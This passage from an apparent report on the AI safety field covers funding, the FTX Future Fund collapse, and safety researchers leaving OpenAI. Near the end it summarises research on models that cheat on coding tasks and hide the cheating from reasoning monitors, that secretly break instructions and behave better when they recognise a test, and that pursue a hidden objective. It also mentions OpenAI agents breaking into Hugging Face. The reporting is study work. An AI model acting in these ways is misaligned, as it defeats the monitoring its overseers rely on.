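The removal test is of limited use for judging what would be lost if researchers left. It measures links between authors, not how many papers would go unwritten or which ideas would be lost. It also assumes that nobody forms a new link after a deletion, though two former students of a departed professor might start working together, or her co-author in the other camp might find a new partner. Nor does it distinguish an author who has many links because she is a brilliant collaborator from one who runs a large laboratory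 and signs every paper. Studies of output in other sciences after a leading author died come closer to the question. The test does support the claim that losing about 200 particular people could leave safety and ethics researchers with much less contact.

### Neglected or dominant

Safety researchers usually describe their field as tiny, and for several years the published counts supported that description. In 2024, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research, estimated in *The state of global AI safety research* that about 30,000 articles on AI safety appeared between 2017 and 2022. Output had grown by 315%, but safety was still about 2% of AI research. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023, but the share was still about 2% because AI research as a whole was growing too.

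Silva and Oduro see AI safety as dominant, and argue that it has used political and financial influence to move attention from harms that AI already does, especially to Black people, to speculative catastrophes. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument: money, talent and attention are limited, so whatever goes to unlikely disasters can't help people AI already harms, such as those an algorithm has refused a loan. Some safety advocates reply that extinction would make every other problem irrelevant. Ethics researchers are also criticized for asking for justice or inclusion without saying what an engineer should change in the model.

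Part of the disagreement is about what counts as safety. ETO found no journal, category or accepted standard that defined it, so it wrote its own, very broad definition. The prominent research clusters it found included algorithmic fairness and gender bias, which Silva and Oduro count as ethics. Semafor reported that some people in the safety field had criticised this broader use of the term and others had welcomed it.

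| Study | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ETO | Anything commonly linked to AI safety or security, including fairness | About 2% of AI articles, 2018–2023 |
| Roytburg and Miller | Safety, including robustness and explainability | About 3% of papers at twelve conferences, 2020–2025 |
| Silva and Oduro | Aligning, interpreting and securing highly capable systems | 3.1% of papers at ten conferences, 2020–2025; 6.4% in 2025 alone |
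| Silva and Oduro, four topics only | Control, scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risk | 0.04% of the same papers, 2020–2025 |
| Strauss and colleagues | Anything that makes models safer or more reliable, including bias and privacy | 12% (universities) and 16% (companies) of generative AI papers, 2020 to March 2025 |

The share of AI research that concerns safety depends as much on which papers are counted in the total as on how safety is defined. ETO has one of the broadest definitions but the lowest overall share, because it compares safety articles with AI articles of every kind, including those from places where few people work on the newest models. Strauss and colleagues find the highest shares because they count only generative AI research from eleven leading institutions.

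Two studies can report similar totals but count different papers as safety. Silva and Oduro found 4,317 papers that both they and Roytburg and Miller had classified. They gave the same label to 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called ethics, but to only 27% of the 1,882 that Roytburg and Miller called safety. They put most of the other safety papers under reliability or general machine learning. The "safety" researchers in the co-authorship study therefore include many people who make image classifiers more robust and may never have thought about a scheming AI, so its network results are weaker evidence about alignment researchers in particular.

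Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, defend the broad usage of "AI safety". They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them by the type of risk they addressed. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, such as an agent tampering with its own reward. They conclude that AI safety continues the ordinary safety engineering of aircraft and medicines, and that equating it with existential risk drives away people who care about safety for other reasons. But their search, which closed in November 2023, included the term "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", so it was bound to find many papers on robustness.

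Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition because AI companies use it to decide which risks require action. They acknowledge that it automatically classes most research on race as ethics, so they also checked what safety papers mention. Only 11% mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. Some of this is unsurprising, because a paper on how a model stores facts has little reason to discuss who gets hurt. But several papers found that the filters and training used to prevent abusive output also harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. These papers appeared as ethics research, although they describe faults in safety measures.

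The conference record gives only weak support to the argument that safety has crowded out ethics. Ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and stayed between 5 and 7% of the total. Safety overtook ethics by growing faster. Ethics might have grown more without the competition, and paper counts don't measure changes in funding or government attention. The record also contains 28 papers on the four most alarming topics, which doesn't fit the claim that catastrophic risk dominates AI research.

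Some kinds of safety research are therefore more neglected than others. By Roytburg and Miller's broad definition, 9,634 people have published on safety and not on ethics, about 16 times McAleese's count of full-time technical staff. Around 87% of them have only one such paper, so most are occasional contributors, but they already know machine learning and some could do more. Far fewer people have published on control or scheming, and a lab that lost its specialists in those areas would find little in the conference proceedings to help it choose replacements.

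## The money: the collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Conference papers show that thousands of people can do some safety research, but doing it full time outside a company usually takes a grant. In November 2022, the field lost one of its largest grant-makers within a few days, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind the FTX Future Fund failed. The fund was less than nine months old. Its grantees lost their income but still had the skills to do the research, so the case shows how quickly a small field can replace lost funding.

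### Who paid for safety research in 2022

Most of the money for independent safety research in 2022 came from a few wealthy donors. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna gave through Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Smaller funds often passed on money from these donors. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals, got about 40% of its 2022 income from Open Philanthropy.

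Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the exchange FTX, was another wealthy donor. At its launch in February 2022, the FTX Future Fund (2022) planned to give away at least $100 million that year and thought it could give up to $1 billion. It aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and AI was one of several interests. Nick Beckstead ran it with a small team that included MacAskill and Aschenbrenner.

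The team wanted to spend quickly. It gave more than 100 people, called regrantors, budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars to award to projects they knew about, and it usually approved their choices within 72 hours. The team also held an open call that drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks, and it funded 4% of them. In an update that June, the FTX Future Fund (2022) reported 262 grants and investments.

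| Route | Grants | Total | AI grants | AI total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31M | 60 | $11M |
| Open call | 69 | $26M | 15 | $5M |
| Chosen by staff | 25 | $73M | 1 | about $4M |
| All | 262 | $132M | 76 | $20M |

(The AI figures for grants chosen by staff come from subtracting the other two routes from the total.)

AI received more grants than any other area but only 15% of the money, less than biological risk or the effective altruism movement. Many of the grants were small. One researcher received $37,500 for work on AI safety, and over 20 students received between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer projects, most of them on AI safety. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, received a much larger grant of $1.5 million for alignment theory.

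The Future Fund's $20 million in under four months is a pace of at least $60 million a year. Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. The comparison is rough, because Open Philanthropy counts the full value of a multi-year grant in the year it makes the grant, so its totals vary widely from year to year. Still, the Future Fund was on course to rival the field's largest funder within a year of opening.

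### November 2022

On 10 November the Future Fund's whole team resigned. They wrote in their letter that they expected the fund to be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). They also wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business that had financed the fund. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

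Some grantees never received the money they had been promised. Others had been paid but did not know whether they could keep the money, because a bankruptcy court can order recipients to return payments that a company made before it failed. Grants paid after 11 August, three months before the filing, were most at risk of being reclaimed. The American Bankruptcy Institute (2023), summarising a Reuters report, described researchers at leading universities who never received their funds and others who were trying to return grants before anyone ordered them to. When the MacArthur Foundation left nuclear security, it did so gradually, which gave its grantees time to look for other funding. The Future Fund's grantees had no warning, and some risked having to repay money they had already spent.

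The collapse also hurt organisations that gave grants. The Future Fund's largest published award was $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors. Fortune (2022) noted that Longview's website listed both MacAskill and Beckstead as advisers, and that the status of all the fund's grants was unclear four days after the resignations.

Open Philanthropy was the obvious replacement, but on 10 November it paused most new longtermist funding (its term for grants aimed at humanity's long-run future, which included AI safety). It kept its existing commitments, continued to consider urgent requests and promised its core grantees enough money to avoid serious disruption. Longterm Wiki attributes the pause to the FTX collapse and a fall in Meta's share price, on which much of Moskovitz's fortune depended. For several weeks, no large funder in the field was making new grants as usual.

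Emergency help still came within days. EA Forum's *FTX-collapse-related resources* lists an offer of emergency funding from Nonlinear, a small non-profit, on 13 November and a call for applications from Open Philanthropy on the 16th. The call was open to people whom the Future Fund had never paid, and to people who had received money but wanted to set it aside for FTX's customers and creditors. Donors with at least $100,000 to give could add to this effort. Open Philanthropy staff explained that these donors could instead ask to see particular kinds of application and fund those themselves. At the end of January 2023, Open Philanthropy ended its pause, which had lasted less than three months, and set a higher bar for new grants.

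### How far and how fast the field recovered

The collapse is hard to find in the headcounts. McAleese's estimate of the number of technical safety researchers doubled between 2022 and 2025, and his table lists no technical organisation that closed in 2022 or 2023. But a table compiled in 2025 would probably miss a group of two or three that closed soon after the collapse, and it can't include a student who took another job because a $20,000 grant never arrived.

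The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research all date from 2023. In April of that year, five months after FTX failed, the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became the institute. Apollo received $882,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund the same year. So the new money came from a government that had not been a major funder before and from an existing donor.

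The recovery was partly luck. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy, and governments and donors who had ignored AI safety soon took an interest in it. Without that interest, the recovery would probably have been slower. The Future Fund was also so young that few organisations had come to depend on it. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, written in the year after the collapse, put the loss to longtermist causes at potentially hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but this was money that people had expected to receive in the future.

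Small grants to individuals recovered much more slowly than budgets for organisations. The Long-Term Future Fund was a natural place to apply for people who had lost their Future Fund regrants, but in 2023 it was short of about $450,000 a month. Several new funders together committed $8.5 to 9.7 million for the year, though *Observations on the funding landscape* could not establish how much of that was additional. The Long-Term Future Fund made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024, then only 20 in 2025, and closed in August 2026.

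Small grants like the Future Fund's returned in 2026. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for safety careers, has made over 1,200 grants worth $9.15 million, nearly all of them that year, and decides on its smallest ones in about five days. Manifund, a funding platform founded in 2023, gives regrantors budgets to spend on their own judgement, much as the Future Fund did. Its founder, Austin Chen, came from Manifold Markets, a prediction market in which the Future Fund had invested $1 million.

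Total funding recovered to far above its old level. Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund together gave about $80 million to AI safety in 2023. In 2025 the main philanthropic funders gave about $566 million. The later figure covers more funders and a broader range of work, so the actual growth was less than sevenfold, but funding surely grew faster than the number of researchers.

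This suggests that money is easier to replace than people. The year after the collapse, the teams giving out Open Philanthropy's AI safety money were too short-staffed to spend a much larger budget well. Good grant-makers are still scarce, and funders hire them from one another. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that funds academic research, lost the head of its AI safety programme to the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. By November it had not named a successor or announced the winners of two funding calls it had meant to decide by the summer. The departure may not have caused the delay, but each of these programmes has only a few people who can judge a technical proposal.

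The FTX collapse is a limited test of the comparison, though, because the researchers never left. They were still available when new funding arrived, often within months. If funding had not returned for five years, many of them would have found other careers, and a new donor could not have immediately replaced their experience.

### Who pays now

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, last updated on 1 November 2026, lists what each main funder gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses based on public statements.

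| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
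| Four smaller funders | $7M | $33M |
| Total | $566M | $1,852M |

Most of the 2026 column is planned spending, and some of it will go to other subjects. Coefficient Giving has set aside its $1 billion for catastrophic risks in general, and Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit that also has to cover animal welfare. By the autumn, Coefficient's public database showed about $287 million in relevant grants for 2026. Three large commitments missing from the database bring the visible total to about $527 million, roughly half of the planned $1 billion. One of them, $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, is slightly more than all the other funders in the table combined gave in 2025.

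Governments and companies appear to add less, judging from public information. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million for alignment research. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and several philanthropic funders, but nobody has published how much each one paid. In the United States, the military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation offer university teams awards of about $1.5 million each. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up a $10 million safety fund in 2023, which now appears to be winding down.

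Companies spend more on their own safety teams, but they don't publish the amounts. If each researcher costs $600,000 a year, about twice a typical salary at OpenAI or Anthropic a few years ago, the 85 people McAleese counted at the three main labs would cost about $50 million a year, and the 373 Glass.ai counted at four labs would cost about $220 million. Neither figure includes computing power, which may cost more than the staff.

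Together these sources come to roughly $2 billion for 2026, if every plan holds. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, a Tom's Hardware report, gives the four companies' planned capital spending, much of it on data centres for AI. Safety funding would be about 0.3% of that. Still, the field can probably now pay all its researchers, which it worried about in 2022.

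### From one donor to one industry

The field became more dependent on one funder after FTX collapsed. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave about 57% of the combined AI safety money from itself, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. In 2025, under its new name, it gave about 72% of the total in Manifund's table. If the plans for 2026 hold, its share will fall to 54%. Moskovitz also pays for nearly half of this year's main round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and contributes to Lightcone Commons, a new joint fund. Including that money, the share that depends on him is about 56%.

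The effect of his withdrawal is clearer in dollars. Without Coefficient, the field would have had about $157 million in 2025, just over a quarter of what it received. In 2026 it would have around $820 million, more than all funders gave in 2025. By that measure, the field could now survive losing its largest donor, if the others give as much as expected and are willing to fund the same work.

Both conditions are doubtful. The largest of the new funders, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of OpenAI. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) valued the stake at around $130 billion and reported a pledge of $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", with at least $1 billion to be invested across all programmes in 2026. Resilience includes making models safer, protecting young users and preparing for biological threats. In 2024, the latest year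 with public tax data at the time, the foundation gave away $7.6 million in total. By November 2026 it had not published the AI resilience grants it was finalising in June, so its $250 million in the table is an estimate.

Anthropic's staff may give much larger sums. Its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued this pledge in early 2026 at about $37.8 billion, based on the company's valuation then. That is nearly ten times what Coefficient had given away in its history. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has also pledged 5% of its shares, and that non-profits are preparing to expand. These donors will choose among many causes, and their pledges don't set a date for giving. But several of them have close ties to effective altruism,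 so AI safety will probably get a good part of the money.

In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, the Axios reporter Bradley Olson (2026) expects the share listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) estimates that $40 billion a year depends on those two listings. If safety research comes to rely on this money, a fall in AI shares would hit most of its new donors at once. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in 2022, when Meta's shares fell and FTX failed.

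Money from the labs also creates a possible conflict of interest that Bankman-Fried's money did not, because some of the recipients investigate the companies whose shares fund them. Redwood Research, a non-profit, was one of the outside groups that examined the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Stan reports that it runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, and Manifund mentions a grant of more than $70 million over two years. If Redwood depended on the OpenAI Foundation instead, readers would have reason to question its findings, even if they were honest.

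Coefficient's donors have faced the same problem. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Forbes India's *Change agents* put the stake at about $500 million. The couple moved it into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, partly to dispel any appearance of a conflict of interest. In October 2026 Coefficient went further and announced that, by default, it would give the Against Malaria Foundation any shares it acquires by investing in AI companies.

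Some independent groups have several funders. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, raised over $30 million in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a Georgetown University research centre and the Frontier Model Forum's fund among its main supporters. Few small groups have the staff to apply to so many places. Coefficient acknowledges in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* that its main donor is badly placed to support some areas and organisations. Those organisations need a funder with no stake in the labs. Astralis, which takes no money from the major AI companies or their employees, plans to give about $100 million in 2026, or 5% of the expected total.

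## OpenAI after its safety researchers left, 2020 to 2025

When FTX failed, safety researchers lost their funding but could carry on once new money arrived. OpenAI had the opposite problem: it had plenty of money and lost many of its safety researchers. In late 2020 and early 2021, Dario Amodei and a group of colleagues left and founded Anthropic. In May 2024 the two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team resigned and the company closed the team. That autumn it also closed its AGI Readiness team. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for systems that could do most economically valuable work.)

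OpenAI published safety research before and after each of these departures, which allows a rough comparison. When researchers leave, a company can lose their skills, their projects and their influence over its decisions. OpenAI did not lose all three at once, and some were much easier to recover than others.

### The group that founded Anthropic

OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December that Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. He had helped build the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and had set the company's research direction with Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. He and a handful of colleagues were planning a new project that would probably focus more on research and less on products. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wished them well.

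The group soon had at least ten members. Tom Brown had been the lead engineer on GPT-3. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Henighan had worked with Dario Amodei on scaling laws, which predict how much a language model improves as developers add data, parameters and computing power. Chris Olah led work on interpretability, Jack Clark led policy, and Dario's sister Daniela oversaw safety and policy. Ben Mann, Nicholas Joseph and Amanda Askell also joined.

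OpenAI therefore lost capabilities researchers and safety researchers at the same time. The people who left knew how to train a large model, so they could start a competing lab, which alignment specialists alone could hardly have done. NDTV attributes Amodei's departure to differences over vision and approach. He believed that scaling would make models far better, and he wanted to develop them according to his own principles.

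Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models, left separately in early 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center. Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI researcher, started a group there to test frontier models, and that group became METR. METR relied partly on expertise from OpenAI when it investigated the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

### What OpenAI did in the next two years

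OpenAI made Mira Murati senior vice president of research, product and partnerships, and gave her the job of bringing safety into all three. Altman claimed that the company's focus on safety research had never been stronger, even though many of the people responsible for it were leaving. The research that followed gives his claim some support.

The best example is learning from human feedback. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei, Brown, Jan Leike and two others published an experiment that used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Christiano, Amodei and Brown had since left OpenAI, but Leike joined from DeepMind in early 2021 and took over the alignment work.

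A year later Long Ouyang, Leike and colleagues published InstructGPT. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers that contractors had written. Then they trained a second model to predict how contractors would rank GPT-3's answers, and adjusted GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model scored highly. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI used a similar method to build ChatGPT. BTW Media credits Leike with a part in InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4.

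So this line of research survived, but under favourable conditions. The method was already published, and OpenAI could hire one of its inventors, Leike, from DeepMind. John Schulman, a co-founder who had devised the training algorithm that InstructGPT used, had stayed. Hiring Leike left a gap at DeepMind, as 80,000 Hours warned can happen in small fields.

Interpretability recovered more slowly. Olah's team published a study of neurons in an image model in March 2021, as he was leaving. OpenAI then published little on the subject until May 2023, when its researchers used GPT-4 to explain the neurons in GPT-2. Meanwhile, Olah built up a new interpretability group at Anthropic. The delay of about two years may partly reflect other priorities, but a delay is to be expected when a specialty depends on a few people who leave together.

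Alignment research at OpenAI also stayed small, as Aschenbrenner's 2023 count showed. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), the research had three parts: training models on human feedback, to help people evaluate other models, and to do alignment research.

### What the leavers built

Anthropic started with $124 million. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) put this at 6.5 times the average Series A, a start-up's first large funding round. The company first used the same human feedback method as OpenAI. In December 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a written list of principles. AI feedback then replaces human judgements about which answers are harmful. OpenAI might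 have developed something similar, but the field now had two well-funded groups trying different methods.

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a responsible scaling policy, which tied the safeguards on a model to the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar document, its Preparedness Framework, three months later. The order suggests that the researchers who had left influenced OpenAI from outside, but it isn't proof, because METR's staff had been encouraging several labs to write such policies.

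By McAleese's count, Anthropic had more than twice as many technical safety researchers as OpenAI by 2025, although nearly all of Anthropic's founders had worked for OpenAI in 2020.

### The Superalignment team and its 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI founded a team to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), by Sutskever and Leike, set the goal of solving the main technical problems within four years. The two thought superintelligence might arrive within the decade.

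They argued that existing methods would not be enough. Learning from human feedback depends on people being able to tell which of two answers is better. If a model writes a million lines of code that people can't check, they can't give it reliable feedback.

The team's plan, which Leike also discussed in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, was to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one. OpenAI could then run it on vast amounts of computing power. To make the automated researcher trustworthy, the team would:

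- use AI systems to help people judge other AI systems
- study how a model trained on tasks that people can supervise behaves on tasks they can't
- automate the search for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside models
- train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to check that the tests caught them

This plan depended on computing power, so OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike said that most of the existing alignment team had joined the new one, along with researchers from elsewhere in the company. This gave the work more weight, but also meant that a single decision about the team would affect most of the company's alignment researchers.

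Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. One of his sources listed several possible interpretations. The table applies them to the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

| Interpretation | Each of years 1–3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Mostly at the end | 1–2% | 14–17% | 20% |
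| 20% every year | 20% | 20% | 80% |

The last of these doesn't fit the wording well. Under either of the others, the promise was less generous than it sounded, because the words "to date" fixed the amount while the company kept buying more chips. If OpenAI's computing power doubled in a year, an even 5% would become 2.5% of the new total. And if OpenAI planned to deliver most of it in the fourth year, the team could not have shown in the first year that the company was breaking its promise.

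### The weak-to-strong experiment

The team's best-known result came out in December 2023. People will one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are, and researchers can't yet test this directly. As a substitute, Collin Burns, Sutskever, Leike and nine colleagues had a weaker AI model supervise a stronger one.

They trained a model of about GPT-2's ability on a task and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. Then they trained GPT-4 on those labels. They compared the result with two benchmarks, the supervisor's own score and the score GPT-4 reached when they trained it on correct labels:

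performance gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (best possible score − supervisor's score)

For example, suppose the supervisor gets 60% right, GPT-4 trained on correct labels gets 90%, and GPT-4 trained on the supervisor's labels gets 75%. Training on the supervisor's labels has then recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%. A score of zero would mean GPT-4 had learned to copy its supervisor, mistakes included.

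GPT-4 did better than its supervisor in nearly every case. On language tasks, the researchers added a training term that encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own confident answers when the supervisor disagreed, and it then performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It did much worse at predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the task that matters most for learning from human feedback.

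The comparison with superintelligence is imperfect. GPT-4 was trained on huge amounts of human writing, so it had probably already learned many of these tasks, and the weak labels only had to bring that knowledge out. A superhuman system might know things that no human has written down. Still, the experiment was new, other groups could repeat it, and it did not need 20% of OpenAI's computing power.

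### How the team lost its influence and then its leaders

Six people who knew the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. It got far less through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more computing power between reviews, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including Murati, took part in the decisions. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

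In November 2023 Sutskever and other members of OpenAI's board voted to dismiss Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever lost his seat on the board. He did not formally resign from the company until the following May, but Kahn's sources said that he never returned to work or directed the team again. They believed the team had lost its only member with enough standing to argue for its computing power.

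Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after this episode, and another said it had existed from the start. Both accounts could be right, and in either case the team had lost much of its influence before its leaders left.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in the same week of May 2024. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes Leike as saying he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time". He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

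OpenAI then closed the team and moved its remaining 25 or so members to other groups. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024) reported the company's explanation that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization* reported that Schulman would become scientific lead for alignment. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, promised rigorous testing. In Kahn's account, they now put much more weight on testing models under development than on theories about future ones.

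More people left over the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned in April, said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. He thought those who left had given up one by one, and he described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI.

His count is an estimate by a critic who had already left. It may include governance staff, and it leaves out people who worked on the safety of existing products. But Goldman's article also names eight researchers who had left, including Schulman, whose departure meant OpenAI had lost two heads of alignment in less than three months.

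The people who stayed had reasons to keep quiet. According to Kahn, OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements that threatened their equity if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing its paperwork. Kahn's sources still spoke anonymously, some because they feared losing their shares. Such reports can make discontent look more common than it is, since unhappy people are more likely to talk to journalists, but the agreements would also have kept complaints from becoming public.

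### Which projects moved and which continued

Leike joined Anthropic later that month. He announced that his new team would work on scalable oversight (helping people supervise systems that are hard to check), weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research. These had been the main parts of the Superalignment plan. Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu, who had all worked on the weak-to-strong experiment, also went to Anthropic. Schulman joined in August and left after about six months.

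Twelve people wrote the weak-to-strong paper, and at least seven of them had left OpenAI by the end of August 2024. Sutskever, Leike, Burns, Kirchner and Wu had left, and the company had dismissed Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April over an alleged leak.

Researchers who left OpenAI continued to work on the idea at Anthropic. In June 2025 a group that included Burns and Leike published a method for training a model without any human labels, by searching for answers that are consistent with one another. On tasks such as checking the answers to school maths problems, this worked as well as training on correct labels. Anthropic also took up the plan to test safety methods on models that researchers had misaligned on purpose. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues there trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and three of the four teams they asked to find it succeeded.

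At least two parts of the Superalignment plan seem to have survived at Anthropic. The job changes probably delayed the work by only months. The transfer was much easier than that of the sapphire measurements, which took Glasgow's physicists two summers. The people who held the tacit knowledge moved together, to a lab that already had large models and a similar culture.

Other work continued at OpenAI. In June 2024, three weeks after the team closed, its former members published a way to break GPT-4's internal activity into 16 million features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Leike and Sutskever were co-authors, although both had left, as was Gabriel Goh, who had worked with Olah before Anthropic's founders left. In 2025 OpenAI researchers used the same kind of method to study why a model trained to give bad advice on one subject may start behaving badly on others. They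 found an internal feature resembling a "toxic" persona that they could turn up or down.

Three further pieces of work concern reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer:

- **Deliberative alignment.** Melody Guan and colleagues published this method in December 2024. Developers train the model on the text of their safety rules and then teach it to reason about those rules before it answers. Earlier models had to infer the rules from thousands of examples. The new method made models better at refusing harmful requests, and also less likely to refuse harmless ones.

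- **Monitoring of reasoning.** In March 2025 Bowen Baker, Leo Gao and colleagues used one model to read the written reasoning of another that was solving programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cases in which the model cheated, compared with 60% when it could see only the model's actions. Penalising suspicious reasoning during training often just taught the model to hide its cheating.

- **Training against scheming.** In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research tested whether deliberative alignment could stop models from secretly breaking their instructions. In one reasoning model, o3, such behaviour fell from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were in a test, and this accounted for part of the improvement.

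Baker, Gao and Manas Joglekar, who also co-wrote the deliberative alignment paper, had all worked on the weak-to-strong paper. OpenAI's later safety research therefore came partly from people who had stayed. This fits what Kokotajlo told Goldman, that some former members of the team had moved to groups where they could do similar work.

OpenAI partly replaced the safety researchers it had lost by recruiting from two of the three outside evaluators in McAleese's table. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni were working for the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research when they led a 2025 paper, written with researchers from many organisations, on why developers should preserve the ability to monitor models' reasoning. Both later joined OpenAI. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* describes their dismissal in October 2026.

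The four-year deadline and the 20% promise did not survive anywhere. The research that continued at OpenAI mostly concerned the models it was selling or about to sell, where Altman and Brockman had said the company would put its effort. This work may be more useful than research on hypothetical superintelligence. But OpenAI created the Superalignment team because it thought that improving today's methods would not be enough, and none of the 2025 results shows that this view was wrong.

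Sutskever's research also became less visible after he left OpenAI. He founded Safe Superintelligence, which, according to Infobae's *Cómo el temor a una IA fuera de control* (2026), aims to develop superintelligence without being distracted at first by commercial products. The company published almost nothing in its first year, so other researchers could not build on any results it had.

### The end of AGI Readiness

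In October 2024 Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, announced that he was leaving after six years, and the company closed his team. The team worked more on policy and preparedness than on technical alignment. Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that the teams he led had started OpenAI's programme of outside testing and led the work on its first system cards, which describe a model's risks at release.

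His reasons were different from Leike's. He wanted more freedom to publish, and he thought people were right to doubt policy proposals from employees with money at stake. He had helped write OpenAI's publication rules and thought some limits were reasonable, but the rules had become too restrictive for him. He also thought he had already told the executives and the board most of what they needed to hear. He still believed most people should take a job at OpenAI if they could get one, and that safety research there was especially valuable.

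The team's economists moved under OpenAI's new chief economist. Its other members went to various groups, and some of its projects went to a new Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. OpenAI closed that team too, in early 2026, and moved its seven members elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Each time a project changes hands, the new owners are likely to know less about why the previous ones made the choices they did.

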